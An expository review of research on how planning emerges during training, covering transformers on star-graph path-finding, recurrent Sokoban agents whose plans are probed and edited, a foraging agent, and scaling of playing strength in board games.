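Adding parameters didn't reliably help Saparov and colleagues' networks learn. In one experiment, the researchers fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and trained networks of widely different sizes, with four seeds each. The loss first fell to a plateau near 1, and the larger networks got there sooner. But the researchers found no relation between a network's size and how long it took to leave the plateau.

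Whether a network learned the task depended heavily on chance. In a second experiment, they trained 14 seeds at each graph size for 236 million examples, and the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs got bigger. That share reflects only whether each run had learned the task by the end of training, so it could decline gradually across graph sizes even if every successful run learned abruptly. Someone who trained a single network at each size might instead see a sudden cutoff, at a size that depended on the seed.

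### Training at one fixed depth

Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs with one depth and one number of branches, so it couldn't learn an easy version of the task first. Their small transformer has eight layers with one attention head each, and it trained on 100,000 graphs for 500 epochs. They trained it separately on graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches.

The network's learning curve typically has two stages. In the first, it learns to pick any neighbour of the source, and its accuracy on unseen graphs rises to 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of branches. This takes longer with more branches, and with ten the network never learns to do it. In the second stage, accuracy either jumps from 1/*k* to nearly 100% or stays at 1/*k*. The jump occurred at depth three with two, three, four and five branches, but never at depth four.

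The loss on unseen graphs drops sharply just as accuracy jumps. Loss is a continuous score, so counting only the model's top choice doesn't explain the jump. When accuracy never jumps, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on unseen graphs rises, because the network is memorizing individual graphs.

Xu and colleagues infer from the abruptness that the network discovers the complete strategy in a single step. The curves are consistent with that, but a sharp onset alone doesn't establish that the network's internal mechanism changed suddenly.

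Using more layers (16 or 32), more attention heads or wider activations did not help the network learn depth four, and some of these changes worsened its results at depth three. With eight heads, for instance, it no longer learned the version with five branches. So the earlier suggestion that a depth threshold might come from having too few layers doesn't fit this case.

The most direct evidence comes from a different way of training the same 1.6-million-parameter network. Xu and colleagues first taught it to write out the whole backward path, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to give the answer immediately. After this training it solved two-branch graphs perfectly, or almost perfectly, at depths of up to six, without writing anything. It had failed at depth four on two-branch graphs when it trained on answers alone. The network had room for the computation, and ordinary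 training didn't find it. (With three or more branches, the gradual method brought no improvement beyond depth three, so capacity probably does matter there.)

### Larger models

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned five pretrained language models on the same task. The table shows in how many of the five branch settings each model did significantly better than guessing. A dash means they did not train the model at that depth.

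| Model | Training graphs | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Scale helped much more with breadth than with depth. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 4,000 times as many parameters as the small transformer. It solved the ten-branch graphs at depth three, which the small one could not, but it got no deeper. These models also differ in more than size. Qwen3-8B reached the same depth as Qwen2.5-32B with a quarter of the parameters, so the newer generation's pretraining must have helped.

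The successes at depth five follow no clear pattern in the number of branches. Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten but failed with four. If success depended only on whether a model could handle depth five, having fewer branches should not make the task harder. Luck in individual training runs is a more natural explanation, especially since Saparov and colleagues' results varied so much with the seed. Xu and colleagues report only one result for each setting, so their results can't confirm this.

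The larger models also trained on fewer graphs, because of the cost. Judging by the batch sizes in the paper, the Qwen models received roughly 250 to 310 weight updates, compared with nearly 49,000 for the small transformer. The Qwen models' training curves have the same two stages, and their failures all occur in the second. A plateau that would have ended after a thousand updates would look like a permanent failure in these experiments. Xu and colleagues argue that more data alone is unlikely to raise the ceiling, because it did not do so for the open models, but they say they can't rule it out.

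OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, its March 2026 model, so Xu and colleagues tested it by prompting alone. They turned off its written reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. The model performed above chance up to depth seven and failed at depth eight.

That figure of seven is their "latent planning capacity", a thresholded score. A model has the capacity at a given depth if its skill is significantly above zero (at a strict level, *p* ≤ 0.00001) for at least one of the five branch counts. The skill itself declines much more gradually. Averaged over the branch counts, GPT-5.4 with examples was nearly perfect at depths three and four, then scored 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. Without examples, it scored 0.96, 0.86, 0.46 and 0.19 at depths three to six.

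The threshold also depends on the size of the test. The GPT models answered 100 questions in each setting, and the other models answered 2,048. With two branches, a model needs 72% correct to pass on 100 questions, a skill of 0.44, but only about 55% on 2,048, a skill of about 0.09. Without examples, GPT-5.4 had a skill of up to 0.23 at depth six, which failed on 100 questions but would have passed on 2,048. Its reported capacity is five, but would probably have been at least six on the longer test.

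A fine-tuned model tends to be either perfect or at chance at the depth it trained on, depending on whether learning succeeded. When a model works from a prompt instead, its accuracy falls gradually as depth increases, which reflects how reliably it carries out a computation it already has.

Fine-tuned models also lose skill gradually on graphs deeper than those they trained on. For each model, Xu and colleagues took the version trained on the hardest setting that model had solved and tested it at depths three to ten. All were nearly perfect up to their training depth, and all but Qwen2.5-7B stayed above chance at least one step beyond it. The best were above chance up to depth eight, although no model trained directly on depth six had learned anything.

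Many of the errors on these deeper graphs were near misses, in which the model named a node on the correct branch but too far from the source. In the example graph, a model might trace the path back from 8, stop one node short of 5, and answer 1. Near misses made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. First-node accuracy counts them as wrong, and skill can even fall below zero, because guessing among the source's neighbours would sometimes give the right answer. A score for how far back the model had traced would show a gradual decline. Models still in the first stage of learning never made near misses.

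### Why the score waits and then jumps

Once a network has learned to output a neighbour of the source, its only remaining error is choosing the wrong neighbour. To reduce this error, it has to connect the target to the source through every intermediate node. If it misses even one link, its choice is no more accurate than a guess.

Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a formal argument. They suppose that the solution consists of *l* subroutines in sequence, each a lookup of an adjacent node, and that the network must pick each one from *C* candidates. If any wrong pick makes the answer arbitrary, the loss doesn't show which picks are right, and the network has to search through *C*^*l* combinations. With ten candidates, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and 10,000 for four. On this account, the network makes no useful progress during the plateau, then finds the right combination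 by chance.

Real networks can be partly right, though, because their components have continuous strengths. A toy calculation shows what difference this makes. Suppose a path of depth *m* needs *m* lookups, each with a strength *a* between 0 and 1, and the network's skill is the product of the strengths. Training raises each strength in proportion to how much that would raise the skill, which is to say in proportion to the product of the *other* strengths. If all of them start equal, then

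d*a*/d*t* = *a*^(*m*−1)

Starting from *a* = 0.1, the time to reach full strength is:

| Depth *m* | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 333 |

Each extra step in the path multiplies the training time needed by four to seven. A model trained for 20 units of time would learn depth three perfectly and show no sign of learning depth four, even though depth four isn't different in kind. If a model fails abruptly at one depth, the reason could therefore simply be that training ended too soon.

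The toy network also has a plateau and a jump. At depth four, the skill is still below 1% after 90% of the learning time. It passes 6% at the 97% mark and rises the rest of the way in the last 3% of the time. But the individual strengths grow from the start, tripling from 0.1 to 0.3 by the 90% mark. An internal measurement would therefore show gradual growth for most of the period when the score is near zero.

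Raising the starting strength of the lookups from 0.1 to 0.2 also cuts the time for depth four from 49.5 to 12. Pretraining may help a language model partly by raising this starting strength. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B had some skill at depth four when given solved examples, and fine-tuning made it nearly perfect. A higher starting strength can't be the full explanation, because Qwen3-8B had no detectable skill at that depth before fine-tuning and still learned it with three or more branches.

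### How easier problems break up the step

Now suppose the toy network trains on depths two, three and four in equal proportions, and that deeper problems reuse the lookups of shallower ones. The depth-two problems strengthen the first two lookups fairly quickly. Depth-three problems then lack only the third lookup, so any improvement in it immediately improves performance on them. The same then happens with the fourth lookup at depth four. Even though each depth gets only a third of the examples, the network learns all three in at most about 12 units of time, compared with 49.5 when it trains on depth four alone. The average score rises in several small steps, which could merge into a smooth rise if many depths were mixed together.

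Xu and colleagues give this explanation for why their results differ from those of Saparov and colleagues. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) has a theorem that makes the idea precise for a related task, in which the network applies a series of functions one after another. Under idealized training on a mixture of easy and hard examples, the network learns its first layer in the first update, its second in the second, and so on.

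Bachmann and Nagarajan report the best learning curve for judging the order in which models learn. In one experiment, they replaced the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens, so the model had to predict every node on the path from the graph alone. In most cases, the models could not fit even the training data. When they did learn the task, as GPT-2 Large did on a graph with five branches, they learned the nodes nearest the target first and the first node last. Predicting a node farther from the target is in effect a deeper problem, so the small-steps account predicts this order.

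Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed only the training objective. On star graphs with two branches and a depth of four, models trained to predict the next token stayed at 50%, however much data they had. Models that also had to predict the token after that reached 100% with half a million examples, and they still wrote one token at a time when tested. Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer to find out why. The extra prediction gives the first layer a training signal of its own, from which it learns to attend to the target. The second layer then only has to find the node before it. So the extra target lets the network learn one lookup at a time, much as shallower problems do. (Their proof covers paths with a single node between source and target, which Xu and colleagues would not count as requiring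 lookahead.)

They also tested binary trees, in which the path forks at every node. The Clever Hans cheat doesn't work there, and next-token training did improve with more data and larger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the absence of the cheat. It could also be because a tree mixes depths, since the last fork is one step from the goal and the first is several. Their experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

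Adding prediction targets doesn't always teach a model to find paths. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) compared six training objectives on star graphs. On graphs with five branches and paths of length five, models that predicted up to four extra tokens failed. The only objective that gave perfect accuracy trained the model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens would appear.

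The case for mixed depths has a larger gap, because nobody seems to have trained the same network on the same number of graphs with and without the shallow ones. Saparov and colleagues' network saw 883 million different graphs, while Xu and colleagues' saw 100,000 graphs 500 times each. Memorizing graphs helps only when they repeat, as they did in Xu and colleagues' training. The two studies also used different kinds of graphs, and Saparov and colleagues' network could attend to the whole input in both directions, unlike a standard language model. Trainin and colleagues got next-token models to learn graphs of a single fixed shape by supplying enough new examples, so part of the difference in results may be due to fresh data rather than the mix of depths.

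Saparov and colleagues' curves show that mixing depths in training does not remove the plateau. Their networks' loss stayed near 1 for a long time before it fell in some of them. During the plateau, the networks may have learned the shallow problems but not the deep ones, or they may have learned hardly anything. The curves don't show which, because the training curves pool all the lookaheads and the test curves come from ordinary random graphs, which are mostly shallow. Separate curves for each depth would settle the question.

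### Inside the plateau

The two explanations of the plateau predict nearly the same scores but quite different changes inside the network during training. If training is a blind search through combinations, the lookups should be absent until the jump and then appear together. If the lookups strengthen one another, as in the toy calculation, they should be measurable well before the jump.

To find the small transformer's strategy, Xu and colleagues measured what share of its attention to the input edges went to the correct branch just before it answered. Attention spread evenly across *k* branches would give a share of 1/*k*. The share was almost exactly 1/*k* in networks that had failed, and substantially higher in those that had succeeded with three or more branches. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the target, and attention moved back along the path towards the source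 in later layers.

This is good evidence that the successful networks trace the path backwards, but Xu and colleagues did not confirm it with a causal intervention. The measure also missed one success, with two branches at depth three, where the network solved the task perfectly while dividing its attention evenly between the branches. Xu and colleagues suggest that this network follows one branch and, if that doesn't lead to the target, chooses the other by elimination.

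More importantly for the question of timing, they examined only networks that had finished training. The failed networks had begun to memorize after a long plateau, so their even attention doesn't show what a network looks like shortly before it succeeds. Huang and colleagues' attention patterns and the algorithms that Saparov and colleagues extracted also come from finished networks.

*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) compares training runs that differ only in seed. Diffusion language models can fill in the blanks of a text in any order, so on a star graph they can start at the target and reduce the problem to a series of single lookups. On graphs with five branches, a next-token model remained at chance while its training loss fell. Diffusion models could reach near-perfect accuracy, but training was unstable and the outcome varied across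 eight seeds. In one comparison, a successful run filled in the path from right to left and a failed run guessed from left to right, so the same kind of network can learn either strategy on the same task. Researchers could track the order in which a diffusion model fills in blanks at every checkpoint, without probing the model's internals.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) tracked small transformers that learn other tasks abruptly, and found that their attention moved gradually towards its final pattern before the loss suddenly dropped. During the plateau, the networks had learned part of the solution, although their outputs were repetitive and their internal representations were unusually alike. This is evidence for hidden progress rather than blind search. It is uncertain whether this carries over to star graphs, because a partial chain doesn't help there the way a partial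 solution does on many other tasks.

No published study of star graphs or mazes appears to have made the same measurements. The nearest is *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), which trained transformers to predict the behaviour of an agent that visits a series of places in a grid world. The data contained no labels for the agent's current subgoal, but probes could read it from the activations, with an accuracy that rose from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. The researchers repeated this at several points in training, with ten seeds, and found that the probes did worse on networks trained beyond 100,000 steps, so subgoals don't always become easier to read from a network as it trains.

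## Sokoban agents examined throughout training

Researchers have tracked a planning network's internals through training in a different puzzle, the computer game Sokoban. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Even putting a box on the nearest target can be a mistake if it blocks the way to another.

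Most of this work examines the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, an agent that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). The agent is model-free: its designers gave it no simulator of the game in which to try out moves. It learns from reward alone, yet it rivals MuZero, an agent that searches through an explicit model of the game. In the usual setup, the DRC loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

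The version that researchers usually study has three layers, each with a memory of 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run, called a tick, uses the same weights. Reusing the weights could affect how planning grows, because a DRC that has learned to extend a route by one square can do so again on the next tick, anywhere on the board. A standard transformer has to learn each further lookup in a later layer.

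### The benefit of standing still

Guez and colleagues' evidence for planning was behavioural. Their agent solved more levels when it had to wait for some steps at the start. During these "thinking steps", the network repeatedly received the same picture of the board and its moves had no effect, so it could only compute.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC in much the same way. Giving it six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra time.

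The benefit of thinking at each point in training can be measured as the success rate with eight thinking steps minus the success rate with none. Most of this benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps of a 2-billion-step run. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then stayed level on hard puzzles and slowly declined on medium ones.

That decline doesn't necessarily mean the agent planned less. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 40% of levels without thinking steps and 55% with them, and a later one solves 90% and 95%. The benefit has fallen from 15 percentage points to 5. But thinking steps can only help on levels the agent would otherwise fail, and the agent now solves half of those with thinking steps, up from a quarter. Without thinking steps, the agent fails more of the hard puzzles, which leaves more room for improvement and may be why the benefit didn't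 decline there.

The trained agent also gives itself extra time to plan. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan in the network's memory improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and that six forced thinking steps eliminated about 75% of the early circles. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The retrained agent stood still more and circled less, but spent about the same total time on the two.

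If pacing became more common during training, later checkpoints already had some of the thinking time that the test adds, so the measured benefit would fall. Counting the circles at each checkpoint would show whether pacing increased. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly speculate that the network developed better heuristics for when to think on medium puzzles. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to avoid common traps by habit and actually come to rely less on planning. The two success rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

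The early rise is ambiguous too. A better plan helps only if the agent can carry it out, so an agent that forms decent plans but makes mistakes carrying them out would gain little from more time. Planning may therefore have begun some time before the benefit appeared.

### Reading a plan and redirecting it

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan inside a DRC trained for 250 million steps. They gave every square of the board two labels, one for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can be "never". Because the labels describe future moves, the researchers could fill them in only after the agent had finished the level. They then trained probes to predict the labels from the network's memory. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square.

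Each probe's score is its macro F1, which gives each of the five possible answers equal weight. F1 is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer applies and is usually right when it gives that answer. Plain accuracy would be misleadingly high for a probe that always answered "never", because that is correct for most squares. For box pushes, the probes on the second layer had an average F1 of about 0.93. Probes given only the contents of the square, and none of the network's memory, scored about 0.25.

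When the predicted labels were drawn as arrows on the board, they formed routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. Some changed course when they turned out to be impossible. In one set of hand-built levels, the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box and target at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, two steps when it was ten squares long, and three when it was fourteen. One would expect this if a route has to grow back along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

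To test whether the agent acts on these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels that it could solve by either a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. They then used the vectors that the probes had learned to edit the network's memory, marking squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with the correct direction. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made the same edits with random vectors.

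| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Edits made with random probes worked surprisingly often, though their success varied greatly between probes. Trained probes still gave much better results in every layer.

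In another 200 levels that the agent could solve only with thinking time, the researchers inserted part of the correct plan instead of giving it that time. With the right edits, the agent could solve levels of this kind without waiting. This suggests that thinking time helps at least partly by supplying a missing piece of the plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried a tougher test, changing single steps of the plan in standard hard levels. With their probe for box movements, they changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% if they counted any alternative direction that worked. With their probe for the agent's own movements, they succeeded in only 7% and 21% of cases. The evidence that the agent acts on a plan is therefore strong for box movements, but for the agent's own movements the results depend a good deal on the test.

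### Fifty checkpoints

Bush and colleagues saved a checkpoint every million training steps for the first 50 million steps, a fifth of the training run. At each checkpoint, they measured how well newly trained probes could decode the agent's plan and how much the plan improved over five thinking steps (15 ticks). They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the agent solved with those five steps than without them.

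The agent's plan became readable early in training, and its ability to improve the plan with extra ticks also developed early. Bush and colleagues describe the representations as developing steadily over the same period in which the agent began to benefit from thinking time, and they don't describe either change as a jump. The probe scores at 50 million steps were still somewhat lower than those for the finished agent, which they take as a sign of slow improvement over the rest of training. They trained the checkpoint probes on a third as many episodes, however, which may account for some of that gap. This pattern is closer to a fast rise followed by slow improvement than to a sudden change. But knowing that the rise came early doesn't establish how fast it was, and a rise over the first ten million steps could look gradual on a plot of 50 million steps and sudden on a plot of 250 million.

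Checkpoints with better probe scores also gained more levels from thinking time. The relationship was strong and held in all three layers. Checkpoints whose plans improved more during the extra ticks also tended to gain more levels. These results fit the idea that one planning process underlies the measurements, but they are limited evidence for it, because almost any two things that improve during training will be correlated across checkpoints of the same run. The evidence would be stronger if redirecting or deleting the plan at an early checkpoint removed the benefit of thinking time there. The interventions in the table used only the finished agent, so they can't show when the plan began to steer it.

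The probe scores should rise as the agent's behaviour becomes more regular, even if its way of representing plans stays the same. The labels record what the agent will do, and at the start of training it moves so erratically that this is hard to predict from anything, including its own memory. Bush and colleagues retrained their probes at every checkpoint because the labels change with the agent's behaviour, but retraining doesn't remove this effect. Running the board-only probes at each checkpoint as well would give some idea of its size.

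### When competition between plans appears

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the network from the 2024 paper and found they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 hold pieces of a plan directly. For example, one channel is active on squares from which a box will move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the agent's success rate fell by 58%, compared with only about 10% when they did the same to the other 37.

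The weights between the channels build the plan. Some pass activity from one square to the next, extending a route. Obstacles produce negative activity, which the same weights carry back along the route, erasing the last few steps. Other weights make channels for different directions suppress each other, so that the most active direction wins (winner-takes-all). In a level with two equally good routes for a box, one of them soon disappeared from the network's memory. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed.

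In 2024 the group found no mechanism for choosing between plans and concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The 2025 paper presents the network as a working example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of system that Hubinger and colleagues worried about. That description is open to dispute, partly because the competition between routes in the network doesn't compare their lengths. A shorter route normally wins because it connects sooner. In one test, the researchers gave the network two nearly complete routes, each two squares short of the target. It chose the one with 13 squares over the one with 7 because the activity arriving along the longer route was stronger.

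Even so, this is a mechanism for choosing between alternatives, and the date of its appearance bears directly on the question of whether a training run has a point before which there is no search. Taufeeque and colleagues went through the checkpoints and averaged two sets of weights. The "self" weights connect each direction's channels to themselves, and should be positive if an active direction reinforces itself. The "cross" weights connect different directions, and should be negative if they suppress each other. The researchers combined the two averages in an index:

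index = (self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

The index was about −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached +1 by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The researchers call this a rapid phase transition.

The formula itself could produce such a jump. Whenever the two averages have opposite signs, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal in size, and the index is exactly −1 or +1 no matter how small the weights are:

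| Self | Cross | Self − cross | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −1 |
| +0.0005 | +0.001 | −0.0005 | −0.33 |
| +0.001 | +0.0005 | +0.0005 | +0.33 |
| +0.001 | −0.001 | +0.002 | +1 |
| +0.1 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +1 |

The weights in the last row are roughly the sizes they reach by the end of training. From the first row to the fourth, the index covers its entire range while the difference between the weights changes by 0.004, about 0.6% of its final value. The difference then grows 350-fold by the last row, but the index stays the same.

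Even steady growth would look like a phase transition on this index. Suppose the self weight rises in a straight line from −0.001 to +0.5 over 2 billion steps, while the cross weight falls in a straight line from +0.001 to −0.2. The self weight passes zero after about 4 million steps and the cross weight after about 10 million. The index therefore goes from −1 to +1 within 6 million steps, or 0.3% of training, although both weights change at a constant rate. When the index reaches +1, the self weight is at 0.3% of its final size.

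The raw weights need not have grown linearly, and the researchers also plotted them separately. The average self and cross weights both stayed near zero for the first 10 million steps. Over the next 9 million, the self weights became positive and the cross weights negative. Their sizes then kept increasing during the remaining 99% of training, to about 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. The raw weights therefore support an early change of sign followed by a long period of strengthening, and give no reason to think that the competition was near full strength at 19 million steps. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the early value of −1 might reflect the opposite pattern, with directions exciting each other, but weights so close to zero would have hardly any effect either way.

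The meaning of the weights at that stage is also uncertain, because the channels were labeled by what they do in the finished network. If the channel for pushing a box right did not yet carry that information after 5 million steps, its connection to the channel for pushing down wasn't a competition between plans, whatever its sign. To find out when the competition began, the researchers could repeat their test with two equal routes at each checkpoint and see when cutting the connections first makes a difference.

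How sudden the change looks depends on the choice of axis here too. The period from 10 to 19 million steps is less than half a percent of the run, so the change looks nearly vertical on a linear axis. It would look much less sudden on a logarithmic axis, because the network's total training nearly doubles over that period.

The thinking-time results come from the same network, so the two timelines can be compared directly. Most of the benefit from extra thinking time was present by 70 million steps, but it kept growing until about 200 million, long after the index had reached its maximum. Continued strengthening of the weights could explain the delay, but so could improvement elsewhere in the network. The researchers also trained four more networks from different seeds and found the same kinds of route-extending weights in all of them and the competition pattern in most. This suggests that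 the result of training is fairly repeatable, but they compared these networks only after training, so the evidence for the timeline comes from a single run.

### How far a route can reach

Another experiment shows why the size of the weights matters as well as their sign. The DRC trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, but with small modifications it can play on larger ones. On zigzag levels, which are simple but long, it solved every board up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one, even with extra thinking steps.

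This apparently hard limit on planning depth, which resembles the abrupt failures on star graphs, can be raised without further training. Taufeeque and colleagues looked at the path channels on large boards and saw that activity faded as a route got longer, and that the plan disappeared after 10 to 15 squares. When they multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, the network could solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25.

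Gradual fading can produce an abrupt limit on route length. This happens if each square passes a fixed fraction of its activity to the next, and a route survives only while at least 10% of the original activity remains.

| Fraction passed on | Squares before the route dies out |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 45 |

An increase in the fraction from 0.85 to 0.95 more than triples the reach of the plan. A test that used only routes of 20 squares would show failure at 0.85 and success at 0.90, as if a new ability had appeared, though the network would be doing the same thing slightly more strongly. (The real network isn't this simple. Larger multipliers made it brittle, and its plans got stuck on wrong routes.)

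Of the Sokoban evidence, this experiment comes closest to showing that gradual strengthening can suddenly increase what a planning network can do. The researchers changed only the strength of existing weights, and the network could then solve a range of levels it had previously failed. But the network had already finished training, so it remains a guess that training extended the reach of plans in the same way.

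### An abrupt shift in a foraging agent

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports a more dramatic change in another model-free agent. The agent lives in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only the 9 by 11 area around it. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Like the DRC, it has a recurrent memory, but the memory isn't laid out like a map.

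Early in training, the agents stayed near their starting point for long periods. At around 20,000 training updates, their behaviour changed abruptly in several ways. They travelled much further, both when exploring and when returning to places they had already visited, and balanced food against water more effectively. They also made tools far more often, and their defence against predators began to improve gradually.

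How abrupt this looks depends on how often the researchers recorded results. They trained each agent for 3 billion steps and logged results every 2,048 updates, or about 134 million steps, which gives about 22 points for the whole run. If the behavioural curves come from these logs, a change between two neighbouring points could have taken more than twice as long as the period that Bush and colleagues covered with fifty checkpoints.

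The measures also shouldn't count as separate evidence of a transition, because one change in how far the agent roams could account for most of them. An agent that stays near its starting point has few chances to gather materials, learn where the water is or return to a distant food patch. Once it starts to travel, these can all change together.

That change might not involve planning. The agent might have stayed put at first because it lacked the skills to survive travelling. As those skills slowly improved, travelling would at some point have become more rewarding than staying. The agent's behaviour could then change quickly even if all its underlying abilities had changed smoothly, because a small difference in expected reward can decide which strategy it learns to prefer.

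Simmons-Edler and colleagues do have evidence that bears more directly on planning. Trained agents tended to return to food patches where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators. From an agent's memory, the researchers could predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance, and these predictions improved over training. But an agent can choose good patches using memory and learned preferences, without working out the consequences of a route. Someone who knows an agent's position and heading can also predict roughly where it will be in 50 steps, even if the agent has no plan.

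Another weakness of the position result is that it depended on a second training objective, which was to report the agent's own current position. Agents trained without this objective moved around in much the same way, though they did worse in large arenas, but their memory predicted position no better than chance. The travelling and revisiting that the researchers had described as planning-like therefore did not require the information they could read from the memory. The researchers also ran no interventions like those that redirected the Sokoban agents, so they did not test whether an agent acts on the future positions in its memory. The paper calls the shift in behaviour abrupt, but an appendix concludes from the agents' growing decisiveness that planning capacity emerged progressively.

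## Board-game networks: playing strength and internal look-ahead

In chess, Hex and similar board games, some researchers have measured how playing strength grows as networks get larger and train for longer. Others have looked for planning inside a single strong network.

Most of these networks learn through AlphaZero, a training method from DeepMind. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. A separate, hand-written program called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The system plays games against itself, which are used to train the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results. The network therefore learns to reach in one pass the conclusions that the search reached by looking ahead. It might do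 this by looking ahead internally, or by recognizing good moves without looking ahead.

### How strength grows with compute

Researchers usually measure playing strength on the Elo scale, which chess federations use to rate human players. If two players have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the first player's expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400))

A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

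In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. The boards ranged from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 checkpoints and played them against one another to rate them, on a scale where perfect play is zero.

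For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating that any network had reached with a given amount of training compute. Each curve starts flat at the level of random play, then climbs in a nearly straight line, by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and levels off at perfect play. Each one-step increase in board size quadrupled the compute needed to beat random play and multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards accurately predicted the results on larger ones.

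Jones had wondered whether the curves would show spikes, which might mean that a network had gained some key insight, but there were none. The formula fitted to the curves has a sharp corner where the climb begins, but a smooth S-shaped curve fits equally well, so the corner isn't evidence of a sudden start. Plotting only the best network at each level of compute hides some jumps, because a jump in one training run won't show if another run is already ahead.

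Ratings rose just as smoothly in two other games. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained networks of many sizes on Connect Four and Pentago, with six seeds for each setting. Ratings rose in a straight line with the logarithm of network size, and flattened only near perfect play. A straight line on the Elo scale means that strength, in the sense of the odds of winning, grows as a power of size or compute. Dividing the gain per tenfold increase by 400 gives the exponent:

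| Game | What increases | Exponent | Elo gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Parameters | 0.88 | 352 |
| Pentago | Parameters | 0.87 | 348 |
| Connect Four | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 |
| Pentago | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 |
| Hex | Training compute | about 1.3 | about 500 |

The straight lines depend partly on the choice of metric, since Elo is a logarithmic scale. If Jones had used win rate against one fixed opponent instead of Elo, the same Hex results would have formed an S-shaped curve, with the win rate rising from 5% to 95% as compute increased about 110-fold.

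### What a rating leaves out

These ratings measure the network and the search program together. Jones's agents searched 64 nodes (positions in the tree of continuations) before each move, and Neumann and Gros's ran 300 search steps, so the search program did some of the planning from the start. Jones also found that an agent with ten times as much training could keep the same rating with about fifteen times less search, down to a single node. The network may have learned to look ahead internally, or it may have become better at judging positions without looking ahead.

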